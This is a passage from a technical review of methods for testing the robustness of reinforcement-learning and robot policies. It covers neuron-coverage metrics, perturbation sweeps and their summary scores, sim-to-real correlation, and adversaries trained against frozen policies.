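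A more serious problem is that the result depended heavily on the threshold. For one digit classifier under one attack, the correlation between coverage and success was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. Researchers have used both thresholds, so two teams could analyse the same images and reach opposite conclusions. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective when generating tests, partly because higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, but they do not consider coverage useless.

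*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison between a coverage-driven search and gradient attacks, which use gradients to calculate how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely. The gradient attacks caused significantly more misclassifications, as in the original study.

The two approaches did find different failures, which is some evidence in favour of coverage. Retraining a classifier on the gradient attacks' images did not fix the failures found by the coverage-driven search, and slightly reduced accuracy on them. The coverage-driven search can rotate and blur images, which the gradient attacks cannot, but retraining still did not fix its failures when Yang and colleagues removed those options. To show that coverage itself makes the difference, the search would still need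 to be compared with a random search that changes images in the same ways.

### Coverage as a way to choose training data

The strongest positive result in reinforcement learning comes from *Robustness and performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Nima, Han and colleagues, 2021). Its method, the Genetic Algorithm of Neuron Coverage, creates altered inputs that activate as many of a network's neurons as possible. From a population of candidates, the algorithm keeps those with the highest coverage, then combines and changes them to make the next generation. The researchers applied the method to self-driving, where a network has to make the correct decision for different views of the road. On a database of driving scenes in four environments, the best accuracy was 97.75 per cent, higher than that of earlier methods.

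The algorithm maximised coverage, but the higher accuracy may have had another cause. Altered images add variety to the training data, which often helps however the images are chosen. To test whether coverage made the difference, researchers would have to train a second network on the same number of altered images, chosen without regard to coverage. The accuracy figure is also a limited measure of robustness as a policy's user would understand it, because it counts correct decisions on road images and does not account for how a bad steering decision on one frame changes the road the car sees in the next.

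Yang and colleagues ran that kind of control on classifiers. They altered training images at random, kept the ones the classifier got wrong, and sorted them by whether they raised coverage. They then retrained classifiers on one group or the other and compared them on 11 robustness measures. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one would probably have appeared in at least some of the measures. Dong and colleagues found a similar result with their 75 retrained classifiers. Larger gains in coverage from the added images were not associated with larger gains in robustness, and for top-k coverage on one dataset the relationship was negative.

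Coverage can also be part of the training objective. In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) replaced the usual count of active neurons with a smooth measure that training can optimise. The measure is highest when each neuron's outputs are spread evenly over its range. They trained classifiers to both reduce errors and raise this measure, then compared them with ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained on attacked images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. PGD and C&W are two standard attacks.

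| Training method | No attack | Random noise | PGD attack | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 80% | 13% | 14% |
| With coverage | 81% | 80% | 28% | 14% |
| On images attacked by PGD | 79% | 79% | 71% | 74% |

Training for coverage doubled accuracy under PGD, and nearly doubled it on a second dataset, from 24 to 47 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that raising coverage can improve robustness. But the benefit depended on the perturbation. It disappeared under C&W on CIFAR-10, and on a dataset of clothing images, random noise lowered the coverage-trained classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the ordinary one's by 5. Piat and colleagues describe the coverage-trained classifiers as slightly better on every measure of adversarial robustness, but their figures don't support this.

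Training on attacked images was far more effective, but less so when the attack also aimed to raise coverage. A classifier trained on images that PGD had altered both to cause errors and to raise coverage scored only 34 per cent under ordinary PGD. Piat and colleagues attribute the modest benefit of coverage to regularisation, a general effect that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. They conclude that coverage is not a relevant way to measure or improve robustness.

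### A measure without thresholds

Some of coverage's problems come from the crude way it counts neurons. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and takes account of neurons that vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, the score is

$$NLC_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)|$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)$ is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the test set, or the variance when $i=j$. The total is the sum over all layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the older measures.

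Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, it is 100 and the later tests are ignored. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of test photographs 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42 per cent below the highest. In every network they examined, the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total.

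Two testers who ran the same episodes in different orders could report different NLC scores for a policy. NLC would also depend on reward scale, as neuron coverage does, because a DQN's last layer outputs action values. Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the variances of well-learned action values by 100.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues validated NLC. The validation assumed that a test set that reveals more faults should have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test can expose a fault while running only a small part of the program, and a thorough test set can run nearly all of the program without exposing any faults. Similarly, a test set of only adversarial images could reveal many faults but leave most normal behaviour untested.

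This argument also weakens some of the evidence against coverage. If high coverage was never supposed to mean many failures, a low correlation with attack success is unsurprising. But researchers then need other evidence that coverage is worth measuring. Kim and colleagues accept that the purpose of coverage is to ensure a test set can detect most of the faults that would otherwise appear in use.

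### Judging test sets instead of policies

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage for judging test sets, but some studies use it to score networks. Its failure to rank policies by return, or classifiers by robustness, doesn't refute its original use. Statement coverage doesn't rank programs by quality either, since a badly written program can reach 100 per cent.

Kao and colleagues keep to that original use in ADEPT, their 2026 tool for computing coverage and related measures. ADEPT scores a test set for a given model, and one intended application is to pick a small but adequate set of inputs from a large pool when labelling is expensive. It reads its inputs from a saved file, so to use it for a policy, a tester would first have to record the states from some episodes. The tester could then at least compare two sets of states on the same policy.

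ADEPT also computes a mutation score. It makes many altered copies of a network, called mutants, and reports the share that the test set distinguishes from the original. This score is more directly linked to faults than a count of active neurons is. Kao and colleagues describe how the tool works but do not test whether any of its scores predict failures. The tool's release is therefore evidence only that people still want to compute coverage, and does not show that coverage is valid.

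The reply doesn't rebut the studies of test sets, which concern the uses that defenders of coverage have in mind. The Super Mario Bros. study and Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether coverage identifies tests that find failures, and Yang and colleagues examined whether a coverage-driven search finds more failures than an established alternative. The results were mostly unfavourable to coverage. The experiments by Al-Nima and colleagues and Piat and colleagues concern training, so they are weak evidence about test sets either way.

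Kim and colleagues suggest a fairer trial, in which researchers build each test set by adding tests to the previous one and check how coverage changes as the sets get better at detecting faults. This would suit reinforcement learning because the policy stays the same throughout. For example, a tester could start with ordinary CartPole episodes and add episodes with more extreme starting states. Coverage would be useful if the additions that raised it exposed more new failures than additions of the same size that did not raise it.

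## Tests that measure performance under noise and changed conditions

A more direct way to assess a policy's robustness is to change the conditions and measure how much return it loses. Researchers often run a sweep, which repeats the test at several strengths, from no perturbation to a severe one. A sweep needs no access to the network's neurons, so testers can run the same one on policies with different architectures and training algorithms. The result is a curve of return against perturbation strength. There are several ways to reduce this curve to a single number, so two testers can draw opposite conclusions from it.

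### How a sweep works

A typical sweep has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that its weights stay the same throughout the test.
2. Choose a perturbation and a range of strengths. In CartPole, this could be random error in the pole's angle with a typical size of 0, 1, 2 or 4 degrees, where 0 is the nominal condition.
3. Run paired episodes, in which each perturbed episode has the same starting state and random seed as an unperturbed one.
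4. Average the returns at each strength.
5. Summarise the curve.

In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues specify a perturbation's size, where it enters, which quantity it changes, how the software generates it, how often it is redrawn, any schedule it follows and its random seed. These details matter because two errors that a tester could describe as one degree can affect a policy differently. In CartPole, an angle error that changes at every step partly cancels out over time, while one that stays at one degree for the whole episode acts like a badly calibrated sensor, and the policy tries to balance the pole around the wrong angle.

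Pairing episodes by seed reduces the influence of luck, since some starting states are harder than others. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library for testing policies under attack, calculates each episode's seed from the experiment's seed and the episode's number, but not the perturbation's strength. The tenth episode therefore has the same seed at every strength. Paired episodes can still diverge after the start, because a perturbed policy may take different actions.

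Testing one network is enough to find out whether that network is robust, but comparing training algorithms requires several networks from each, because the same algorithm can produce more and less robust policies with different random seeds. In its main tests, RobustRLlib uses five networks per method and runs each for 20 episodes in each condition. This gives 100 episodes per method in each condition, but the sample size for a claim about the method is still five. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling the training seeds, not the individual episodes.

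### Six ways to summarise the curve

Let $J(\varepsilon)$ be the average return at strength $\varepsilon$, so that $J(0)$ is the nominal performance, and let $\varepsilon_{max}$ be the largest strength tested.

| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Return under perturbation | $J(\varepsilon)$ |
| Absolute drop | $J(0) - J(\varepsilon)$ |
| Retention ratio | $J(\varepsilon) / J(0)$ |
| Area under the curve | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{max}\,J(0)}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}} J(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$ |
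| Worst case over the set | Lowest average return under any tested perturbation |
| Normalised score | $100 \times \frac{J(\varepsilon) - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$ |

In this form, the area under the curve is the average retention ratio over the whole range. Testers usually estimate it by joining the tested points with straight lines. In the normalised score, $R_{min}$ and $R_{max}$ are fixed reference returns for the task, such as those of a random policy and an expert policy.

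These summaries can rank policies differently by robustness. Suppose the reference returns are 0 and 1,000. At full strength, policy A's return falls from 1,000 to 600 and policy B's falls from 700 to 560. At half strength, A gets 950 and B gets 580.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at full strength | 600 | 560 | A |
| Absolute drop | 400 | 140 | B |
| Retention ratio | 60% | 80% | B |
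| Area under the curve | 87.5% | 86.4% | A |
| Worst case over the set | 600 | 560 | A |
| Normalised score | 60 | 56 | A |

Policy A is usually the better choice because it earns more at every tested strength. The retention ratio instead measures how much the perturbation changes each policy's performance, and the ranking it gives depends on the strength. At half strength, A retains 95 per cent of its return and B retains 83 per cent, so a tester who stopped there would have called A more robust on this measure too.

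The retention ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If a random policy earns 550 in this task, a tester might reasonably count only the return above 550. Policy A's return then falls from 450 to 50, so it retains 11 per cent, while B's falls from 150 to 10, so it retains 7 per cent. The ranking reverses even though neither policy's behaviour has changed.

Negative returns make the retention ratio misleading. In Mountain Car, a fall from −100 to −200 gives a ratio of 2, as if performance had doubled. In one of RobustRLlib's tasks, where a robot arm reaches for a target, the highest possible return is 0, so the ratio is undefined for a perfect policy.

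The normalised score avoids these problems within a task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, RobustRLlib's reference returns are −20.27 and 3,234.3, so a return of 1,600 scores about 50. Scores are harder to compare between tasks because the upper reference is chosen differently. In Hopper it comes from an expert policy, in one maze task it is the physical limit on speed, and in another it is the nominal performance of one of the algorithms being compared. A score of 80 is therefore more impressive in some tasks than in others, and an average over tasks combines scores measured against different standards.

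Averages can also hide rare failures. A CartPole policy that lasts 500 steps in nine episodes and 10 steps in the tenth has an average return of 451. Mohan and colleagues' library therefore also reports the average return over the worst episodes, known as the conditional value at risk.

### What RobustRLlib found

RobustRLlib contains 23 algorithms. Six are standard, 15 are designed for robustness, and two are designed for both robustness and safety. Some learn online by interacting with an environment, and others learn offline from a fixed set of recorded data. Of the 273 perturbation configurations, 220 change one factor at a time in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, 44 compare different kinds of perturbation on Hopper, and nine belong to a study of combined perturbations.

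The main comparison tested 20 of the algorithms on the 220 single-factor configurations, grouped into four levels of strength. In Hopper, for example, gravity differed from its normal value by 10 per cent at the lowest level and 40 per cent at the highest. Scores fell for both robust and standard methods as the changes grew. The robust methods scored higher on average at every level, but their lead was smallest at the highest level, at 5.1 points, compared with 10.3 points at the lowest.

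Part of this advantage comes from the base algorithms, because the robust and standard groups use different mixtures of them. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with its own base algorithm where possible. Offline methods that train on futures generated by a learned model scored 9.8 points above the standard average but only 2.5 above their base algorithms, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9 for the smaller gain. The two groups of online methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points over their base algorithms, and both intervals were entirely above zero. The evidence that robust training helps is therefore stronger for online methods.

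Differences in training may explain some of the online gains. DR-SAC uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and trains under randomised physics. In the three walking tasks, its training varied gravity by up to 10 per cent, so the mildest gravity tests were at the edge of its training range. Two methods that train against an adversary trained for about five million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept the original researchers' settings for those two methods, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adversary from that of extra training.

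Some methods outperformed others on perturbations they weren't designed to handle. Among the online methods, DR-SAC also led on delayed actions, and ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that alters observations, also led on corrupted actions. Among the offline methods, different algorithms led on different perturbations. All of these tests used Hopper, and Chen and colleagues caution that the ranking depends on the task and the exact perturbation. A user who expects delayed actions should therefore test methods with delays, including methods that weren't designed for them.

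Chen and colleagues then tested the strongest online method and the strongest offline method under combined perturbations. In Hopper, they changed friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its motors and delayed its actions by one or two steps, all in the same episodes. In a second task, a robot arm had to push an object. Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores, and every combination reduced performance more than any of its perturbations did alone.

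In Hopper, the delay alone removed about two-thirds of the score, which makes this result less surprising. It is more informative to test whether the perturbations make one another worse. If a delay alone leaves 60 per cent of a policy's performance and extra friction alone leaves 70 per cent, the two together would leave about 42 per cent if their effects were independent. A much lower result would show that each perturbation does more damage when the other is present.

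### A policy that succeeds but breaks its safety limit

A policy can perform nearly as well under perturbation and still be unsafe. In one of RobustRLlib's tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer more than 30 centimetres under 14 changed conditions, such as a heavier cabinet, a slippery handle or a delayed command. A separate cost measured how far the arm pushed its joints towards their limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. The tests used three networks per method and 128 episodes per condition.

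| Method | Opened the drawer | Stayed within the joint-limit budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO, trained under randomised physics | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO, which also penalises uncertain safety outcomes | 99.6% | 84% |

If the sweep had measured only success, the two methods would have appeared equal. DR-PPO's training objective did not include the joint-limit cost, so the policy had no incentive to stay within the budget. The 0 per cent figure doesn't show that the changed conditions caused the violations, since a policy trained without the limit may exceed it in the nominal task too. Safety measures, like returns, should therefore be reported with their nominal values.

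### When the ranking changes

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether perturbations lower every policy's score by the same proportion, in which case a nominal test would be enough to choose the best one. It tested seven publicly released vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The benchmark does not describe any of them as trained by reinforcement learning, and models of this type usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The results are therefore weak evidence about policies that learn from reward, though they are useful for studying the measures.

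Each model attempted 40 tasks under 22 perturbations at three strengths, with five seeds, totaling 13,200 perturbed episodes. Another 200 episodes without perturbations served as the reference. Every episode counted as a success or a failure.

| Model | Clean success | Perturbed success | Drop (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 34.3 | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 36.0 | 62.3% |
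| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 37.6 | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 35.7 | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 43.9 | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 | 50.2% |

AVA-VLA did slightly better than CogACT in clean episodes but almost nine points worse under perturbation. The clean difference is two episodes out of 200, which could easily be chance, so only the perturbed test separated the two models. The rest of the ranking was fairly stable, with the same two models at the top and the same two at the bottom. Which model is least robust depends on the metric, since AVA-VLA has the largest drop but UniVLA has the lowest retention ratio.

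*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which tested 17 robot policies on eight tasks, shows a clearer reversal in ranking. FastWAM succeeded in 97.8 per cent of nominal episodes and π0.5 in 93.3 per cent. When conditions changed during the episode, FastWAM fell to 70.1 per cent and π0.5 to 73.8 per cent. Even the policy most robust to these changes lost 16.7 percentage points.

An average across models can also hide almost total failure in some of them. In LIBERO-MOR, adding irrelevant clauses to the instruction left the seven models with an average retention ratio of 48.5 per cent, but individual ratios ranged from 0.4 to 71.7 per cent. One added clause made two models fail almost completely. Motion blur affected OpenVLA-OFT more gradually, with its retention ratio falling from 60.5 to 28.6 and then 2.2 per cent as the blur grew stronger. TBD-VLA's ratio stayed near 68 per cent at all three strengths.

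The average also depends on how many perturbations of each type the designers included. Ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations affect vision and only two affect the environment. Averaged over the seven models, the retention ratio is 57.8 per cent if every perturbation counts equally and 60.1 per cent if each of the five categories counts equally. The difference is small here, but it could be much larger for a policy that performs very poorly in one category. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that a user who expects frequent communication delays should give those delays more weight.

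### Comparing strengths

Strength levels are only comparable within one kind of perturbation. In RobustRLlib's test of a robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, a blur that cut performance to a third changed the camera image by 13 per cent. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. The policy learned from demonstrations, and its score measures how closely its joint movements matched a recorded demonstration, not whether it inserted the battery.

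*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in the Atari game Breakout that changes the colour of either the bricks, or the score display and the wall above. Both changes affect a similar number of pixels, so if a policy loses more reward under one of them, the number of altered pixels can't explain the difference. The researchers tested ten policies from each of four algorithms, including A2C, PPO and DQN, after every million training steps.

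The levels of a test can even apply different kinds of disturbance. In LIBERO-MOR's test of missing readings from the robot's joints, the mildest level occasionally repeats the previous reading, while the two stronger levels replace missing readings with zero. Three models collapsed at the strongest level, where every reading was zero. The performance curve can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of receiving false zeros. A given disturbance strength may also suit one training algorithm's policies better than another's, which complicates comparisons between algorithms.

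### Measuring the interaction instead of the reward

A fault may take several episodes to lower the return noticeably. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, therefore propose monitoring how efficiently a policy interacts with its environment. Their measure uses the current observation $S$, the action $A$ and the next observation $S'$:

$$P = \frac{MI(S,A;S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}$$

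Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a quantity in bits. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit. $MI(S,A;S')$ is mutual information, the number of bits the observation and action together provide about the next observation. Hafez and colleagues call $P$ "bipredictability".

$P$ cannot exceed 0.5. The mutual information is at most $H(S')$ and at most $H(S) + H(A)$. The denominator is the sum of these two limits, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum.

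For example, suppose the observation and action are two independent fair coin tosses and the next observation records both. The mutual information is 2 bits and the entropies add up to 4 bits, so $P$ is 0.5. If the policy instead always copies its observation as its action, the next observation contains only 1 bit of information. The mutual information is then 1 bit and the entropies add up to 3 bits, so $P$ falls to 1/3. Hafez and colleagues call this kind of reduction "the informational cost of agency" because it arises when actions depend on observations.

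The measure was tested on 21 policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Eleven were trained with SAC and ten with PPO. Each policy ran for 50 episodes, with a perturbation from the 15th onwards. The eight perturbations were three levels of motor noise, two levels of observation noise, two strengths of push and a 10 per cent increase in gravity, for a total of 168 trials.

The researchers sorted each reading into one of three bins and calculated $P$ over windows of 300 steps. They also calculated the uncertainty about the next observation given the current observation and action, the uncertainty in the opposite direction, and the difference between the two. They counted a trial as a detection if any of the four measures moved more than three standard deviations from its pre-perturbation average, and they applied the same rule to the reward.

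| Signal | Perturbations detected | Median delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four interaction measures | 89.3% | 42 |
| $P$ alone | 73.2% | 74 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A new window began every 50 steps, so the median delay was about two episodes for the interaction measures and nine for the reward. According to Hafez and colleagues, monitoring the reward often failed to detect perturbations that the policy could partly compensate for, such as moderate observation noise. An operator might well want to know, before performance suffers, that a sensor is becoming noisy.

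However, detecting a change is different from measuring robustness. A policy that loses no reward under slight noise is robust to that noise, so its unchanged reward is an accurate result. $P$ is also of little use for judging which policy is better. Before the perturbations, it averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, although the SAC policies had returns of roughly 10,000 to 17,000 and the PPO policies 6,000 to 8,000.

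The detection rates may also include false alarms, which the study did not test for separately. The perturbed part of each trial was long enough for 120 non-overlapping windows. A normally distributed signal with an unchanged mean would cross the three-standard-deviation line at least once in about 28 per cent of trials if those windows were independent. Overlapping windows and additional signals raise that chance. The fairest comparison is between $P$ alone and the reward, since each is a single signal under the same rule. $P$ still detected far more perturbations, though some alarms from both signals could be false.

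A companion paper, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues' *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), reports the same detection rates but says they exclude policies whose measurements were unstable before the perturbation. The other paper describes its comparison as covering all 21 policies. If those policies were excluded, the rates would probably be lower for an operator who has to monitor every policy. Both papers tested reinforcement learning only on HalfCheetah, and neither tested how the number of bins or the window length affected detection rates there.

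### Changes that a sweep leaves out

A sweep measures how a policy behaves under the listed changes at the tested strengths and gives no guarantee about other conditions. Five perturbations, each either absent or present at one of four strengths, produce 3,125 combinations. Most sweeps change one factor at a time to keep the number of tests manageable, so they can miss failures that occur only when two factors change together.

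Some tests change the starting state but leave the policy's observations accurate and the environment's rules the same. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), Wang and Liu studied policies for Overcooked, a cooking game, and changed the kitchen before each episode. They could put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, and they measured the strength of a perturbation by the number of changes. These changes could greatly reduce the reward. Wang and Liu chose the changes that they estimated would do the most damage, so their result shows that there are harmful arrangements a noise sweep would have missed, but not that such changes usually do harm.

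The timing of a change also affects success rates, so testing only one timing can misjudge a policy's robustness. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared changes made before an episode with similar changes made during it. A model called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 per cent of episodes when an object's target location changed before the episode, but in only 29.2 per cent when it changed partway through. The pattern was reversed for camera changes, with 6.3 per cent success when the change came before the episode and 60.8 per cent when it came during it.

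Testing more strengths and timings narrows these gaps but can't close them. An adversary that learns to attack the policy can search for damaging cases the tester did not think of, and a formal proof can cover every perturbation within a set limit.

### Simulated strengths and real hardware

Most sweeps take place in simulation, so their practical value depends on whether the simulated changes resemble real ones. For the battery-inserting robot, Chen, Hu and colleagues compared the strengths of two simulated changes with hardware logs. The real robot had a delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.020 radians, both at the second of RobustRLlib's four levels. For these two factors, the lowest level was too mild and the top two were harsher than the robot's normal operation. Other strengths have no such reference point. For example, gravity will not change by 40 per cent for a robot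 on Earth, so a result at that level is best treated as a stress test.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares simulated and real tests more broadly. The researchers ran five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 attempts in three simulators and 1,115 on real robots. They changed the images, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. Each change's score in the table runs from 0 (the least damaging of those tested for a model) to 1 (the most damaging), averaged over the models. The last column is the average correlation between the simulated and real rankings of the models.

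| Setting | Images | Layout | Wording | New objects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena would have led a developer to conclude that layout was the main weakness, but new objects caused the most trouble for the real robots. REALM showed much more accurately which changes mattered. The correlations are uncertain because they compare only five models. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, 14 would have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real ranking, so a single result of that size could easily be chance.

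Briefly training the models on data from REALM before testing them there raised the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, probably because unfamiliar graphics cause some failures in simulation that would not occur on a real robot. However, the tester is then no longer evaluating exactly the same frozen policy. *A Practical Recipe* also warns that too much extra training can teach a model fixed movements and hide how well it copes with change.

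Luck in individual attempts also weakens the match between simulated and real results. A tiny difference in where an object starts can decide whether a robot grasps it, so one simulated attempt may poorly predict the corresponding real one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a remedy that needs no extra real tests. The researchers used the same random seed in both settings, then averaged 20 simulated attempts with starting positions in a two-centimetre square around the real one. This makes the simulated estimate steadier, but it cannot correct a simulator whose friction or lighting is wrong in every attempt.

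## Tests that train an adversary against the policy

Random noise can miss the worst case because the most damaging errors often have to occur in a particular order. Suppose a CartPole policy fails only if its angle reading is wrong in a specific direction at each of ten successive steps. Noise that picks one of two directions at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that sequence in any given ten steps, while an adversary that has learned the sequence can produce it every time.

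*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared random noise with a trained adversary on four simulated robots controlled by PPO policies. Both had the same perturbation budget, which limited how much they could change each sensor reading. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No perturbation | Random noise | Trained adversary |
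|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

The Ant agent kept 93 per cent of its nominal performance under random noise, so it would have looked robust in a noise sweep, but it moved in the wrong direction under the trained adversary.

Choosing the most harmful perturbation at each step separately is not enough either. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks "myopic". They only stop the policy from taking its best action now, while an adversary that plans ahead can steer it into a trap several steps later. Planning a sequence of perturbations is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

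### How the adversary learns

The tester freezes the policy's weights and treats the policy as part of the adversary's environment. Each step of the adversary's training then works as follows:

1. The adversary receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change to the observation.
2. The software trims the change to fit the perturbation budget, which gives a false observation $\tilde{s}$.
3. The frozen policy receives $\tilde{s}$ and chooses an action $a$.
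4. The environment carries out $a$ from the true state and produces a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$.
5. The adversary receives $-r$ as its own reward, and an algorithm such as PPO uses this experience to update it.

For the adversary, the probability of reaching $s'$ is

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$ after receiving the false observation, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ describes the real environment. Neither changes while the policy is frozen, so the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning task. The best solution to that task is the worst case for the policy. The method does not need the policy's weights or gradients.

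*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) sets up the same kind of problem for an adversary that adds a bounded amount to each action. *UACER* (2025) presents a robust training method. As a final test, the researchers freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it.

A trained adversary can expose weaknesses in a policy's strategy as well as in its network. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid with a target and several traps, using an optimal policy stored as a table instead of a neural network. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one square made the policy hit traps repeatedly. The policy's route was the best one if observations were accurate, but it left no margin for error.

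An adversary is much harder to train when the observation is an image, because it has to choose a change for every pixel. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, learns only which way to push the policy's choice of action, then uses the policy's gradients to calculate pixel changes that push it that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so PA-AD has far fewer options to explore as it learns.

### Counting perturbations in CartPole

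Behzadan and Hsu's 2019 benchmark uses a trained adversary to compute two scores. Both depend on adversarial regret, the return a policy loses because of the attack, usually measured over a whole episode.

Resilience is the smallest number of perturbations an adversary needs to cause the greatest possible regret, so a higher number is better. Robustness is the greatest regret an adversary can cause with a limited number of perturbations, so a lower number is better, despite the name.

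The adversary is a DQN. At each step, it receives CartPole's state and the action the policy is about to take. It can do nothing or make the policy take the action with the lowest action value. CartPole has only two actions, so this usually means reversing the push.

Behzadan and Hsu assume that the adversary can always find a false observation that produces the action it chooses. Their scores therefore measure how well a policy recovers from wrong actions, not how easily small input errors cause them. They separate the two because tests based on small input changes mix them together.

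The adversary's reward has four parts:

- It gets 0 for leaving a step alone.
- It loses 1 for each perturbation.
- At the end of the episode, it gains 500 minus the number of steps the policy survived.
- In the robustness test, each perturbation over the budget costs as many points as the budget allows perturbations, so 5 points with a budget of five.

For example, an adversary that ends the episode after nine steps with seven perturbations earns 491 − 7 = 484.

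| Policy | Perturbations used, no budget | Regret, no budget | Regret, budget of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

With no limit on the number of perturbations, the adversary made every policy fail with about seven to nine of them. Episodes lasted only 9 to 12 steps on average, so the adversary interfered with roughly three-quarters of all pushes. Unsurprisingly, the three policies had similar scores under those conditions. A limit of ten perturbations did not separate the scores either, because the adversary needed fewer than ten.

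The policies differed clearly only with the tighter budget of five. The DQN policy lasted about 38 steps, PPO2 about 232 and A2C about 276. With only one policy from each algorithm, this ranking is weak evidence of how the algorithms compare.

The resilience score also depends heavily on the requirement that the perturbations cause the greatest possible regret. For the DQN policy, five perturbations caused 94 per cent as much regret as seven did. If the definition required only 90 per cent of the greatest regret, the policy's resilience would be five or less.

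The penalty for exceeding the budget of five perturbations is also too small. Against A2C, an adversary that stays within the budget and causes a regret of 224 receives a reward of 219. One that uses nine perturbations and causes a regret of 488 loses 5 points for the first five and 20 for the other four, so its reward is 463. Unless the software blocked the extra perturbations, which the paper does not mention, the adversary could increase its reward by exceeding the budget. In that case, the regrets of 224 and 268.2 might come from a temporary stage of its training, and a better adversary might cause more regret with five perturbations.

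The adversary made most perturbations in the first few steps. Behzadan and Hsu contrast this with an earlier assumption that attacks are most effective near the end of an episode. But their adversary ended episodes so quickly that there were few later steps to perturb.

### Comparing two cars by their collisions

An adversary can also act through the environment and leave the policy's observations accurate. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) used this approach in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* to compare two policies for following another car on a motorway, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation learning. The target for both was a two-second gap to the car in front.

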